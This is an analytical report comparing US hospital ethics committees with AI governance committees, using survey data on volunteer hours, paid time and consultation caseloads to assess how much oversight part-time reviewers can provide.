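# Oversight capacity when AI review bodies are volunteer and part-time

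## Hospital ethics committees, AI review bodies and what they share

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) have a committee that reviews each system for risk before staff start using it, and sometimes afterwards. The members often have other full-time jobs. Oversight capacity is how much careful review such a committee can do with its members' hours, knowledge and authority. AI committees are recent, and few researchers have studied them. American hospitals, however, have run similarly staffed committees for about forty years to deal with ethical disputes over patient care, and national surveys record who does that work. Those surveys are useful evidence of what part-time reviewers can manage, provided one allows for the differences between the two kinds of committee.

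### The hospital ethics committee

A hospital ethics committee is a standing group that advises on ethical questions in patient care, reviews hospital policy and teaches staff. Doctors, nurses, social workers and chaplains typically sit on it, sometimes with a lawyer, an administrator or a member of the public. Committees have about ten members in some small hospitals and over thirty in some large ones, according to *Guidance for Healthcare Ethics Committees*, Hester and Schonfeld's handbook for members.

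The case of Conrad, a 68-year-old man with an inoperable tumour, illustrates the three tasks of a hospital ethics committee. Conrad does not seem to understand what is happening around him. His eldest son insists on intensive treatment and has told the nurses to keep out Conrad's other children and his partner of thirty years. The other children would prefer hospice care. Staff have gone along with the son, partly because he is always there. A committee could provide an ethics consultation, advising the family and staff on what to do for Conrad. It could also write a policy on access to patients when relatives are in conflict, and teach staff about the rights of the different relatives.

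Hospital ethics committees grew out of technology that kept people alive. Aulisio (2016), in *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?*, starts with Seattle in 1962, where Belding Scribner had made long-term dialysis possible but had only 17 places for many more candidates. Scribner asked a surgeon and a group of lay people, including a minister, a banker and a housewife, to choose who would get them. They weighed income, marital status and future potential, and critics called them the "God Committee". Aulisio does not count this as a modern ethics committee, but it met the same need to decide questions that arose from medicine and that medical knowledge could not answer.

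The name itself spread after a court case. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled on Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in a persistent vegetative state whose parents wanted doctors to withdraw her ventilator. The doctors feared a lawsuit. The court held that they would be immune from liability if a hospital ethics committee agreed that she had no reasonable chance of regaining awareness. According to Annas and Grodin (2016), in *Hospital Ethics Committees, Consultants, and Courts*, the judges wanted to help the family and also to keep such conflicts out of the courts. No other state gave committees this power over liability. Heitman (1995), in *Institutional Ethics Committees*, adds that the judges took the idea from an article by a physician, Karen Teel, and wrongly assumed that hospitals commonly had such committees already. In 1982 a survey of 602 hospitals found one in only 3 percent.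 (Aulisio gives 1 percent for the early 1980s.)

Hospital ethics committees became more common when medical associations began to promote them as an alternative to federal oversight. In 1983 the federal government issued the "Baby Doe" rules, which treated withholding care from severely impaired newborns as discrimination. The American Hospital Association and the American Academy of Pediatrics responded that local ethics review would work better. Heitman reports that 60 percent of hospitals in a national survey had a committee by 1985. Maryland made committees compulsory in 1987. Two years later, 55 of 63 surveyed Maryland hospitals had one, compared with 29 of 114 in neighbouring Virginia, where many administrators saw no need for them.

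Congress considered a national requirement for hospital ethics committees in 1990 but dropped it, because committees were new and nobody knew how effective they were. The Joint Commission, the private body that accredits American hospitals, still made a "mechanism" for considering ethical issues a condition of accreditation from January 1992. Accreditation affected a hospital's eligibility for payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. By the late 1990s, over 90 percent of hospitals had a committee.

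The rule left staffing, training and hours to each hospital. In 2023 The Joint Commission's *Requirement for addressing ethical issues* still specified only a "process" that staff, patients and families could use. Cynthia Barnard, a hospital quality executive interviewed for *The Joint Commission's Updated Ethics Standards Spark Debate* (2023), recalled that over thirty years of inspections, inspectors usually did not raise ethics and never asked about committee members' training. This is one person's memory, though a colleague from another health system gave a similar account. Heitman predicted in 1995 that hospitals that set up a committee mainly to satisfy the rule would be unlikely to have an active one for some time. Nearly every hospital has a committee because of the requirement, so the existence of a committee does not show how much work it can do.

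Hester and Schonfeld compare three ways committees handle requests for help. The whole committee can take up the case, which brings in many professions and partly makes up for a lack of deep expertise, but a full committee is slow to assemble and can overwhelm a family. A single trained consultant can respond quickly, but the hospital then relies on one person's judgement. Many hospitals choose a small on-call team drawn from the committee, which keeps much of the speed and some of the variety. Scheduling often determines the choice. Annas and Grodin, who have both served on such committees, observe that monthly meetings are common, so only one or two members can help with a live dispute. In all three models the outcome is normally advice, although a few committees may decide certain kinds of case.

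### IRBs and AI review bodies

An institutional review board (IRB), which many countries call a research ethics committee, must approve research on human subjects before it starts. The American system dates from the National Research Act of 1974 and followed scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers deceived African American men with syphilis and left them untreated for decades. Federal regulations require IRB members to decide whether the expected benefits outweigh the risks and whether the researchers obtain informed consent. Hospital ethics committees have no comparable rules to apply and, unlike IRBs, rarely have the power to stop what they review.

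An AI review body is any group inside an organisation that examines AI systems for risk before or during use, whatever it is called. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating algorithm review boards for organizational responsible artificial intelligence governance*, interviewed 17 technical staff at a variety of organisations and published what they call the first detailed findings on such boards in practice. They confirmed that the finance sector uses the boards and found extensive use in health care. The research is young, and 17 interviews cannot establish how common the boards are. *Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Management* already proposes a long list of duties for hospital AI committees: reviewing vendors' algorithms, auditing them for bias, overseeing their introduction, monitoring performance and writing policy.

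### What "volunteer" means

Most ethics committee members are salaried staff who get neither pay nor released time for review work, so the common term "volunteers" is a little misleading. A nurse on the committee draws a full salary for nursing and is still expected to work the same shifts, so each hour spent on a case comes out of patient care or the nurse's own evening. Those hours don't appear as a line in the employer's budget. Danis, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals*, estimated that in 71.1 percent of hospitals nobody received money specifically for ethics work.

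An unpaid outsider is in a different position, working for free for an organisation that pays other people to do the rest of its work. According to *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog* (Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux, 2022), Google expected this of the eight members of an external AI council it set up in 2019.

A volunteer also differs from a paid part-time member, who may receive a fee or protected time, meaning hours that the employer releases from the main job. *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for* (Wasserman, Brummett and Navin, 2023) reports a survey of 133 ethics consultants, most of them in large cities and teaching hospitals. The pay arrangements it found included monthly retainers, hourly rates and "partial buyouts". Among the 12 people who reported the size of their buyout, the average was 0.3 of a full-time equivalent (FTE) post, or about 12 hours a week. A member with that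 much paid time can put off ward work to finish a review, which a volunteer mostly cannot do.

### How a review body catches a risk

A review body catches a risk only if the system reaches the reviewers, they notice the risk, and someone acts on it. As a formula:

P(caught) = P(reached) × P(noticed, given reached) × P(acted on, given noticed)

Each "given" restricts the count to cases that got through the previous step, so the multiplication holds even if the steps influence one another. Suppose that in an invented hospital, 60 percent of risky systems reach the committee, the members notice the risk in half of those, and managers act on 70 percent of the risks that the members notice. The share of risks acted on is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21. Almost four in five go unaddressed, even though each step works at least half the time. Perfect reviewers would raise the share only to 0.42, because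 40 percent of the risky systems would still never reach the committee and managers would still ignore 30 percent of the warnings.

Expertise and time matter most for noticing problems. A member who cannot understand a technical evaluation will not find its flaws, and an expert with only ten minutes may miss them too. Staffing matters at every step. Someone has to run intake, where project teams report and describe proposed systems, and someone has to look for unreported systems. After the decision, someone has to check that the team made the changes. Authority affects whether teams must submit their systems and whether they must follow the body's decision.

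Google's council had trouble at all three steps. Candelon and colleagues write that it was unclear which projects the members would monitor and which executives would act on their recommendations, and that Google planned only four meetings a year. The company dissolved the council after eight days, too soon to tell which of these faults would have done the most damage.

Improving one step can make another worse. Annas and Grodin report that some doctors find it very hard to reject an ethics committee's advice, because they may be sued if the patient then gets worse. They suspect that this discourages some doctors from asking for advice. If so, giving a committee more authority makes action on its advice more likely but reduces the number of cases it receives. Similarly, a committee that persuades every department to submit its systems, but gets no extra hours, has less time to review each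 one.

The formula also leaves out the harm from false alarms. A committee that blocked every system would stop every risk that reached it, but the organisation would also lose all the useful systems.

### Proposals to copy the hospital model

Several writers want AI review to borrow from these older committees. Reid Blackman argued in *Harvard Business Review* in April 2021 that a company using AI needs an IRB, and IEEE's *How Institutional Review Boards Can Reduce AI Risks* took up the idea the same month. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *The Ethics of Managing People's Data* recommends a corporate IRB of four to seven people, including a compliance specialist, a data scientist and a business executive. The full board would meet only for some reviews. Candelon and colleagues describe IRBs as the best way health care and biotechnology have found to handle ethical dilemmas.

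The usual argument for review by committee is that the members have varied backgrounds. An article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that federal rules require an institutional review board (IRB) to have at least five members of varied backgrounds, including at least one from outside the institution. It argues that this variety helps IRBs spot problems in proposed research. The article also proposes combining the IRB with the disclosure review board, a committee that checks whether releasing a data set would expose the people in it. *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* adds that a standing committee can accumulate precedents in a field with few settled rules.

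Others start from the hospital ethics committee. In The Hastings Center's *Why Health Care Organizations Need Technology Ethics Committees*, Alan Cossitt, a hospital chaplain who has also developed neural networks, proposes a technology ethics committee that would work beside the clinical committee and the IRB. It would first ask whether the hospital should use a given product. Cossitt argues for a separate committee because clinical committees mostly consider individual cases, not the large-scale effects of technology. *High-reward, high-risk technologies?* describes a stricter plan, in which a committee of ethicists, engineers, clinicians, patients, administrators and a lawyer would have to approve a new AI technology before anyone in the organisation used it.

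Cossitt calls the clinical ethics committee a successful model, and the case for copying it depends on that judgement. The evidence is mixed. Annas and Grodin, who write from inside the field, conclude that ethics committees and similar procedures have had no measurable role in improving end-of-life care. Wasserman and colleagues, however, cite studies in which patients who received an ethics consultation spent fewer days in hospital, with no difference in mortality. They are somewhat sceptical of these results, since most are old and hospitals do not choose cases for consultation at random. Even if the results hold, shorter stays would be weak evidence that committees find hidden risks. *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* states that no AI ethics committee yet had an established record of effectiveness, and that no older committee was a perfect analogue.

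Candelon and colleagues, Cossitt and the IAPP publication all discuss what reviewers should examine, but none gives a figure for the hours members would need.

### Where the comparison weakens

An ethics consultation usually answers a request about one patient, while AI review usually comes before use and concerns a system that may affect thousands. Everyone on the ward can see a quarrel like the one around Conrad, and someone will probably ask for help, but a biased algorithm may upset nobody because no single patient can see how it treats the others. Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed* describes a widely used algorithm for identifying patients with complex needs, which underestimated the future health needs of Black patients. The algorithm had no IRB oversight because hospitals used it for case management, which does not count as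 research. An organisation that relied on its existing IRB to review AI systems would miss many of them for the same reason. Hadley and colleagues likewise conclude that IRBs alone are insufficient for governing algorithms.

The skills required also differ. Annas and Grodin believe that the vast majority of ethical disputes in hospitals are really problems of communication and group dynamics, which a good consultant can often resolve by getting people to talk. Determining whether an algorithm works on a particular hospital's patients instead requires local validation, which means testing the system on the organisation's own data and in its own working conditions. It also requires monitoring the system's performance and effects for as long as it is in use.

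Committee members have had little preparation for reviewing AI. *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* cites a 2017 review of 66 studies and 106 ethics courses that included no targeted training on AI in health care. Such courses have probably appeared since then, but members who joined earlier would have to find time for them, which volunteers do not have. The hospital surveys therefore probably understate the shortage that an AI review body would face with the same members and hours.

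The remaining difference is the degree of commercial pressure. Hester and Schonfeld warn that a risk manager or administrator on an ethics committee may feel torn between the patient's interests and the institution's, but a dispute over one patient's treatment seldom involves a vendor and a launch date. The IAPP paper describes the weeks or months that an IRB can take as unrealistic for AI development. Candelon and colleagues want review boards to have a veto, but they also tell chief executives to ensure that the boards do not impede innovation. They describe a drugstore chain whose AI system consistently recommended closing shops in neighbourhoods with large minority and low-income populations. Senior managers stepped in and accepted the losses. A volunteer committee with only advisory authority would have had to persuade them to do so.

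## Who does the work, for how many hours, and who is paid

The best evidence on who staffs hospital ethics work comes from several papers based on one national survey. *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021) describes the survey's design and the changes since 2000, and a paper by Danis and colleagues reports the staffing, hours and pay. Newer figures exist, but they come from hospitals that chose to take part.

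### How the survey worked

The research team drew a random sample of 600 from 4,687 American general hospitals. They grouped the hospitals by number of beds and sampled a larger share of the large ones, where they expected most ethics consultations. Hospitals with 500 or more beds made up 6 percent of the country's hospitals and 27 percent of the sample. The team weighted the answers so that the results would describe all general hospitals.

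At each hospital, a research assistant phoned the operator and asked for the ethics consultant. If there was none, the assistant tried the ethics committee, then the chief executive's office, the chaplain and the patient advocate, until someone agreed they were the person most actively involved in ethics there. This "best informant" answered for the whole hospital. Between March 2017 and September 2018, 462 hospitals took part, a response rate of 77.1 percent, and 372 of them went on to complete an online questionnaire of up to 105 questions. Sixteen of those questions closely matched ones from a survey that Fox and two other colleagues ran in 1999–2000, so the answers can be compared over time.

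Although the response rate was high, only 30 hospitals with fewer than 100 beds answered the online questionnaire. Half of American general hospitals are that small, so any statement about "the average hospital" depends heavily on those 30. The informants also probably answered mostly from memory, and in a hospital where several offices deal with ethics, one person may not know what the other offices do.

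### People and hours

Danis and colleagues asked about each hospital's "ethics program", meaning any person, committee or office that officially supports ethics there. The hours therefore cover teaching and policy work as well as consultations.

The average hospital ethics programme had 11 people, roughly two-thirds of whom gave it less than an hour a week. Only 5.9 percent of hospitals had anyone working on ethics full-time. The median programme used 9 person-hours a week in total, and the mean was 29.1. The mean is much higher because informants at a few programmes reported very large totals, including one of 1,595 hours a week, equivalent to about forty full-time posts. The median is the better guide to a typical hospital, which spends about one working day a week on ethics, divided among about eight people.

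Those hours are also very unevenly divided. Informants reported each person's time in bands, and the researchers counted everyone at the middle of their band, so that someone giving five to nine hours counted as seven. Applying the same method to the average numbers of people in each band gives the following:

| Hours a week per person | Average number of people | Hours they supply |
|---|---|---|
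| Under 1 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 1–4 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| 5–9 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 10 or more | 0.65 | 15.0 |

The total is 29.3 hours, very close to the published mean. (The number of people adds up to 12 instead of 11, presumably because of rounding and missing answers.) On average, less than one person per hospital supplies half the hours, while the eight least active members together supply about a seventh. Many hospitals have no one this active, and some large ones have several. The number of members on a committee is therefore a poor measure of how much work it can do.

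Only 2 percent of the people who carried out consultations were ethicists by profession, according to Fox and colleagues, while 24 percent were doctors, 23 percent nurses, 11 percent social workers and 10 percent chaplains. Even the best informants, defined as the people most involved in ethics at their hospitals, usually had some other main role. In 2000, only 4 percent of them described their main role with the word "ethics" or something similar. By 2018, 23.7 percent did, but at about three-quarters of hospitals the leading person on ethics was still mainly employed to do something else.

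### Paid time

Danis and colleagues found that 71.1 percent of hospitals paid nobody specifically for ethics work, and that 83.0 percent had zero FTE of paid time for it. Both figures exclude answers that the researchers judged implausible, such as one informant's report of seven people who each gave less than an hour a week, alongside two full-time posts' worth of salary. With those answers included, the shares are 61.6 and 76.3 percent, so on either count most hospitals set aside no money for the work.

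Large hospitals are different. The first four columns below show the survey's averages by hospital size. The last two convert the paid posts into hours, at 40 hours per FTE, and compare them with the hours people worked.

| Beds | People | Hours worked per week | Paid FTE | Paid hours per week | Paid share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–99 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 100–199 | 10.0 | 19.8 | 0.1 | 4 | 20% |
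| 200–299 | 15.2 | 50.8 | 0.1 | 4 | 8% |
| 300–399 | 18.9 | 39.2 | 0.1 | 4 | 10% |
| 400–499 | 15.5 | 76.3 | 0.7 | 28 | 37% |
| 500 or more | 20.8 | 104.0 | 1.0 | 40 | 38% |

The largest hospitals earmarked pay for about 40 of the 104 hours a week that people there spent on ethics work. The other 64 hours, more than one and a half full-time posts, came from people whose salaries were for other work. Among the size groups that averaged any paid time, the unpaid share was largest in hospitals with 200 to 399 beds, which had enough ethics work to occupy a full-time person but paid for about half a day a week.

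These percentages are rough because a published figure of 0.1 FTE could mean anything from two to six hours. More importantly, 251 hospitals gave usable answers about hours and only 188 about FTEs, so the columns describe somewhat different groups. A few big programmes may also have raised the averages for large hospitals considerably.

The 64 hours are not strictly unpaid, since most members are on salary. Danis and colleagues point out that some may do ethics work as a recognised side duty or in time already set aside for administration. Outside teaching hospitals, many employers do not divide salaries into percentages for different tasks, so the survey may have missed some paid time there. The gap measures time that a nurse manager can reclaim for ward work without asking the ethics committee.

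### Whether hospitals think the money is enough

In 2000, 83 percent of informants said their hospital gave ethics consultation enough financial support, but in 2018 only 56.5 percent did. The questions that appeared in both surveys did not cover hours or full-time-equivalent staffing, so they cannot show whether funding fell. Workload did rise, since the estimated number of consultations nearly doubled while the number of people doing them fell from about 29,000 to 27,000. The later survey also reached many more professional ethicists, who are probably harder to satisfy on this question than a chaplain who chairs the committee alongside other duties.

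In hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, where average paid time was zero, 70.6 percent of informants thought the support was sufficient, compared with 31.7 percent in hospitals with 500 or more beds. In Relias Media's *Survey Ethics Consultations Gap Widening Between Small and Large Hospitals*, Fox explains that small hospitals have so little ethics activity that a separate budget for it makes no sense to the people there. That may be reasonable, or it may be that nobody brings the committee its cases, and the two situations look the same to the committee. A review body's statement that it has enough resources therefore doesn't show that it could handle more work.

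The shortage is not mainly due to hostile or ignorant management. When asked for their programme's greatest challenge, 48.5 percent of informants named a shortage of time, money, staff or training, and only 3.8 percent named a lack of support from leaders. They rated the responsible executive's awareness of ethics activities at 8.1 out of 10, though an executive can be aware of the work without funding it.

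### Newer figures, and cuts

In 2021 a group of ethicists formed the Clinical Ethics Consultation Benchmarking Collaborative, which collects data so that hospitals can compare their services. Homan and Gremmels (2024), in *The Clinical Ethics Consultation Benchmarking Collaborative Initial Findings*, report 66.17 FTEs across 330 hospitals for 2021. Kusterbeck (2025), in *How Does Your Ethics Program Compare?*, reports 121.8 FTEs across 465 hospitals for 2023. The average per hospital was 0.20 FTE in 2021, the same as in the national survey, and 0.26 FTE, or about ten and a half hours a week, in 2023.

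The apparent growth may have come from the many hospitals that joined the collaborative between the two rounds, if they were better staffed. Mark Repenshek, an ethicist at the hospital group Ascension who worked on the project, also warns that an FTE means different things in different places, since some ethicists spend part of their paid time on management or teaching.

The collaborative's hospitals are probably better funded than most. Homan and Gremmels found that 41 percent of ethics services at critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, received funding. In the national survey, hospitals with fewer than 100 beds had an average of 0.1 people paid for ethics, so very few can have paid anyone. One of the collaborative's founders says that its members are hospitals that are active in clinical ethics or want to be. Even in this group, 93 percent of services at academic medical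 centres received funding, compared with only 15 percent at community hospitals.

Some hospitals have cut paid ethics work. Kusterbeck (2024), in *Ethicists May Face Cuts in FTEs, Less Protected Ethics Time*, describes a programme that dated from the 1990s and had two full-time ethicists, a coordinator and more than 400 consultations a year. The hospital closed it even though its staff were close to the hospital's leaders and had developed measures of their own usefulness. Lindsay Semler, who runs the ethics service at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, says that other hospitals may trim protected time or ask one ethicist to cover several sites. *Ethicists Want to Improve Consults but More and Better Data Are Needed* also mentions institutions that recently dropped their whole programmes. Nobody has counted these cuts, so it is unclear whether paid time is rising or falling nationally.

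### AI governance committees in health systems

Most AI committees in American health systems seem to have many members but few dedicated staff. Elion's November 2025 announcement, *New Report Finds Health Systems Overwhelmed by AI Demand*, gives results from interviews with leaders of more than 20 prominent health systems and a survey of how their committees operate. Two-thirds of the systems involved 15 or more people in AI governance, but over 75 percent ran the programme day to day with the equivalent of two or fewer dedicated full-time staff. More than 60 percent called their resources insufficient, especially for monitoring and local validation, and committees were receiving proposals faster than they could decide on them.

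Elion sells health technology evaluations to hospitals and runs a marketplace that lists vendors' products. It may exaggerate the shortage, because it benefits if health systems conclude that their own committees cannot keep up. On the other hand, its survey may understate the shortage, because "prominent" systems are likely to be better staffed than the rest. Elion's announcement gives no sample size for the survey.

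Two FTEs is more than almost any hospital ethics programme has. But the ethics figures are per hospital, and a health system can own dozens of hospitals, so it could easily have less staff time per hospital. If 15 part-time members each gave half an hour a week, as the national survey assumed for most people in ethics programmes, they would add only 7.5 hours in total, less than a fifth of one full-time post. Members of AI committees may well give more, but Elion's announcement doesn't include their hours.

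Other surveys also found the shortage, but they did not count posts. In August 2026 UPMC, a Pittsburgh-based health system, published a report with the firm KLAS Research based on a survey of more than two dozen health system leaders. Limited resources, too little time and a lack of specialised talent were leading barriers to adopting AI. Only 44 percent of respondents had a dedicated platform or environment for testing AI products. UPMC is independent of Elion, but it has its own commercial arm and promotes a data platform it built for validating AI.

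Black Book Research, a market research firm, asked 182 hospital leaders in late 2025 about their 2026 budgets. According to Advisory Board's *More hospitals are adopting AI. But do they have a governance strategy?*, the median hospital planned to spend 4.2 percent of its IT quality or safety budget on AI governance and safety. Large health systems planned 6.8 percent and small hospitals 2.3 percent. Small hospitals also have smaller budgets, so the difference in money must be much larger than the difference in percentages. A quarter of respondents intended to raise the share by at least two percentage points in 2026.

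None of this independently confirms Elion's staffing numbers, so "two or fewer FTEs" is best treated as a plausible estimate from an interested party.

The part-time members of an AI committee may also be busier than the nurses and chaplains on an ethics committee. HealthLeaders reports that one health system's AI advisory committee includes the chief information officer, the chief data analytics officer and the chief quality officer. Executives like these can get things done after a meeting, but they are unlikely to spend an afternoon beforehand reading a vendor's validation study.

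### The case for volunteers

The main argument for part-time members is that they know how the organisation works in practice. An AI product that performs well in a vendor's test may still fail because night-shift nurses silence its alerts, and a night nurse is more likely to know that than a full-time reviewer in an office. One specialist paid for 20 hours a week can read more than 20 members working an hour each, but brings only one person's view of the hospital.

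Direct evidence that broad membership improves AI review is thin. *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight* reports interviews with members of research ethics committees in Tanzania who deal with AI studies. They thought mixed membership strengthened their decisions but complained about workload. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) describes a 25-member committee, drawn from across the health system CommonSpirit, that turned a vendor away. This shows that a large, mixed committee can refuse a vendor, but a committee of three might have done the same.

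Volunteer committees also have to work to get a broad membership. When *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science* surveyed 36 American academic research hubs, 94.4 percent said that senior leaders took part in decisions about generative AI. Nurses, patients and community representatives took part far less often. Ethics committees have had the same trouble for a simpler reason, which is that relying on spare time favors people who have some. At Cleveland Clinic, according to *Are Ethics Committees Effective?* (2024), committees typically met at 7 a.m. or noon, when ward nurses could not find cover for their patients and many members of the public were at work.

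Cost is the second argument, and it may be decisive for small organisations. A hospital with 5.6 hours of ethics work a week cannot sensibly create a post for it. Volunteers can also outlast paid staff, because a service with no salaries is hard to cut in a bad year. Boulder Community Health in Colorado has run an all-volunteer consultation service for 30 years, according to the Kusterbeck article that also reports the closed programme. Its nine members take turns on call and handle about five consultations a month.

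Boulder is good evidence that volunteers with time can do this work, but not that people can do it around a full-time job. Most of its volunteers are retired hospital employees (five nurses and two doctors), and the others are an ethics professor and a person with a long interest in the subject. The retirees have clinical experience and, unlike nearly every member of an AI committee, no main job. The service has tried several times to pay current staff to do part of the work, but failed because they could not free enough time in a day or week for a complex case.

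### The case against

The failure of those attempts in Boulder points to the strongest objection, that people put off review whenever it competes with their main job. Clinicians will always attend to a patient who needs them now before reading a document that can wait until tomorrow, and usually they should. Claire Horner, an ethicist in Houston quoted in Relias Media's *Making More Protected Time for Clinical Ethics Work*, says that without protected time ethics becomes "a kind of extracurricular activity" and hospitals may do the minimum. Jennifer Walter, who directs medical ethics at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, adds that consultants who lack time may have to make recommendations before they have spoken to everyone involved. The equivalent in AI review would be approving a system based on the vendor's summary.

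In a sample of 104 children's hospitals, Walter and colleagues found that those with more paid ethics time handled more consultations. Fox and Duke (2021), in *Determinants of Consultation Volume*, used the national survey and likewise found that the number of full-time staff was a particularly strong predictor of how many cases a hospital handled. Neither result proves that paid staffing increases caseloads, since a busy service can use its caseload to argue for more posts. Handling more cases also doesn't necessarily mean giving better advice.

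Timing is a further problem for AI review. THMA's *When the Governance Committee Is No Longer Enough* (2026) describes a hypothetical clinical team that wants to start using an ambient scribe, software that listens to appointments and drafts the notes, next week, but the committee does not meet until the end of the month. Either the team waits or the product goes live without review. A monthly meeting suits monitoring even less, because an algorithm's performance can deteriorate on any day. THMA concludes that health systems need full-time AI governance staff. Its evidence is a scan of 15 LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements, which shows that some employers have created such posts but not whether the posts work. THMA acknowledges that the jobs add to the payroll, that few candidates combine the clinical and technical knowledge, and that the holder may achieve little without clear power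 to decide.

Turnover is a weaker argument against volunteer review bodies than it seems. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, lists staff turnover among the difficulties hospitals face in governing AI, but the studies it covers do not establish that capacity shortages cause the other failings it identifies. Volunteers do leave when they change jobs, and their memory of past decisions goes with them. But a committee of 15 can lose one ordinary member without much harm. Losing the person who does most of the work is more serious. On the national survey's averages, ethics programmes get half their hours from people who give ten or more a week, so a programme with only one such person could lose half its capacity if that person resigned. A paid specialist can resign too. Written records and a trained deputy would help in both cases,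 though someone needs time to write the records and train the deputy.

Some hospitals now combine professional ethicists with volunteers. Wellstar, a health system in Georgia, and Cleveland Clinic's Ohio hospitals dissolved their ethics committees and gave the core work to professional ethicists. *Are Ethics Committees Effective?* reports that updating a policy at Cleveland Clinic used to mean consulting 13 committees, that some of these met only quarterly, and that few of their members knew much about policy. The ethicists now call for volunteers from a network of trained staff when they have a specific task, and disband the group when it is done. Network members also learn to spot ethical problems on their own wards and to recognise when they need an ethicist. Hilary Mabel, a former ethicist at Wellstar, warns that the change can hurt long-standing committee members and drive some of them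 away. Neither organisation offers outcome figures that would show whether the change worked.

The arrangement would suit AI review because only some of the work has to be done every week. Registering new systems, chasing missing documents and checking performance must continue however busy the wards are, so those tasks need protected hours. Questions about how a product will behave on a particular ward can wait for a date that suits the nurse who works there, provided her manager finds someone to cover the shift.

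## Whether risky cases reach the reviewers

An ethics committee cannot tell from a small caseload whether its hospital has few problems or few referrals, because the number depends on two unknowns:

cases received = problems that arise × share that someone refers

A review body that receives four cases a year can't tell from that count whether staff referred four of eight problems or four of eighty. Most hospital ethics committees have this difficulty because they wait for people to consult them, as does any AI review body that relies on staff to come forward.

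### How few cases hospitals see

In their national survey, Fox and colleagues asked how many ethics consultations about particular current patients each hospital's service had carried out in the past year. The median was 3. Two-thirds of services had done six or fewer and 14.0 percent had done none, although the busiest reported 750. These percentages exclude hospitals with no consultation service. When those hospitals are included, only 55.3 percent of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds had carried out even one consultation.

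| Beds | Median, 2000 | Median, 2018 | Mean, 2018 | Services with no cases, 2018 | Share of national total, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–99 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 27.3% | 4% |
| 100–199 | 3 | 4 | 15.8 | 7.1% | 22% |
| 200–299 | 6 | 6 | 16.7 | 3.1% | 13% |
| 300–399 | 10 | 14 | 27.5 | 0% | 12% |
| 400–499 | 12 | 26.5 | 65.0 | 0% | 17% |
| 500 or more | 15 | 32 | 74.5 | 0% | 31% |

The last column shows each mean multiplied by the estimated number of hospitals of that size with a service. The column totals about 68,200 consultations, close to the survey's published estimate of 68,000. Hospitals with fewer than 100 beds have 44 percent of the services but about 4 percent of the cases.

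Larger hospitals handle more ethics consultations only partly because they have more patients. A 50-bed hospital with the median caseload handles 2 consultations per 100 beds, and a 450-bed hospital about 6. The gap is much wider among hospitals in the Clinical Ethics Consultation Benchmarking Collaborative, where academic medical centres averaged 33 consultations per 100 beds and critical access hospitals 2.4, according to Health Care Ethics USA.

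The national total rose by 94 percent between the two surveys, from 35,000 to 68,000 consultations. Fox and colleagues attribute the rise almost entirely to hospitals with 400 or more beds, where the median more than doubled. That looks too strong, because by the table's figures those hospitals now carry out about 32,600 consultations a year. They could account for nearly the whole increase of 33,000 only if they had done almost none in 2000. If both totals are right, some smaller hospitals must also have become much busier, although the median for small hospitals was 1 in both surveys.

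### Why staff do not ask

Many people who run these services think they are missing cases. When Danis and colleagues asked for the programme's greatest challenge, 34.0 percent of informants described underuse, meaning that staff did not know about the service, misunderstood it, or saw no benefit in it or need for it. The figure was 50 percent in hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, where underuse was the most common answer, and 16.5 percent in hospitals with 500 or more. The small-hospital figure is uncertain because the published percentages are consistent with as few as 14 replies. People who run an ethics service may also overestimate how much others need it.

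Formal barriers cannot be the main reason that risky cases don't reach the reviewers. In every active service that Fox and colleagues surveyed, anyone involved in a case could request a consultation. Only 2.4 percent of services required permission from the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. However, 55.1 percent required someone to notify that doctor, so a nurse there who doubts the doctor's plan cannot request a consultation without the doctor being told.

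In *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests*, Cederquist, LaBuzetta and colleagues (2021) asked staff at a San Diego health system what kept them from requesting ethics consultations. The service is well organised by the standards of the national survey, with five consultants who take turns on call day and night and handle about 115 cases a year for 808 beds. Of those who replied, 92 percent of doctors and 85 percent of nurses had faced an ethical dilemma at work, but only 51 percent of doctors and 35 percent of nurses had ever requested a consultation. Among those who had never requested one, a third of the doctors and a quarter of the nurses did not know the service existed. One nurse wrote, "Did not know nursing could call Ethics". About 17 percent of the nurses who had never requested a consultation thought the attending physician would not agree to one, compared with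 3 percent of the doctors.

Only 10 percent of doctors and 5.5 percent of nurses answered that survey. People with an interest in ethics were probably more likely to reply, and if so, ignorance of the service is more widespread than reported. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to reply. Of the doctors who had never called the service, 41 percent said they had never felt the need, and they may often have been right.

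Staff also lack a clear signal for when to call an ethicist. Douglas Diekema, a doctor and bioethicist in Seattle, says in Relias Media's *Number of Ethics Consults Could Be Tip of Iceberg* that the reasons for doing so are "softer" than those for calling a lung or kidney specialist. He also says that the call feels to some doctors like admitting ignorance.

Low numbers of ethics consultations can have an innocent explanation. In *Demand for Pediatric Ethics Consults Is Increasing*, the ethicist Aultman suspects that a strong palliative care team has reduced the need for consultations at her hospital, because its members already help families and doctors settle conflicts. *Why Are There So Few Ethics Consults in Children's Hospitals?* argues that ethicists should focus on regular discussion of ethical issues across the hospital. If that worked, formal requests might well fall. An innocent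 explanation is harder to find for the children's hospital in *Specific Trends in Pediatric Ethical Decision-Making*, which averaged four consultations a year over 18 years and recorded none in 2005 or 2008.

Comparing a hospital's number of consultations with that of similar hospitals gives a rough check on whether it is missing cases. Fox told Relias Media that a major teaching hospital with only ten consultations a year would be an outlier, since the median for such hospitals is 41. But the other hospitals may be missing cases too.

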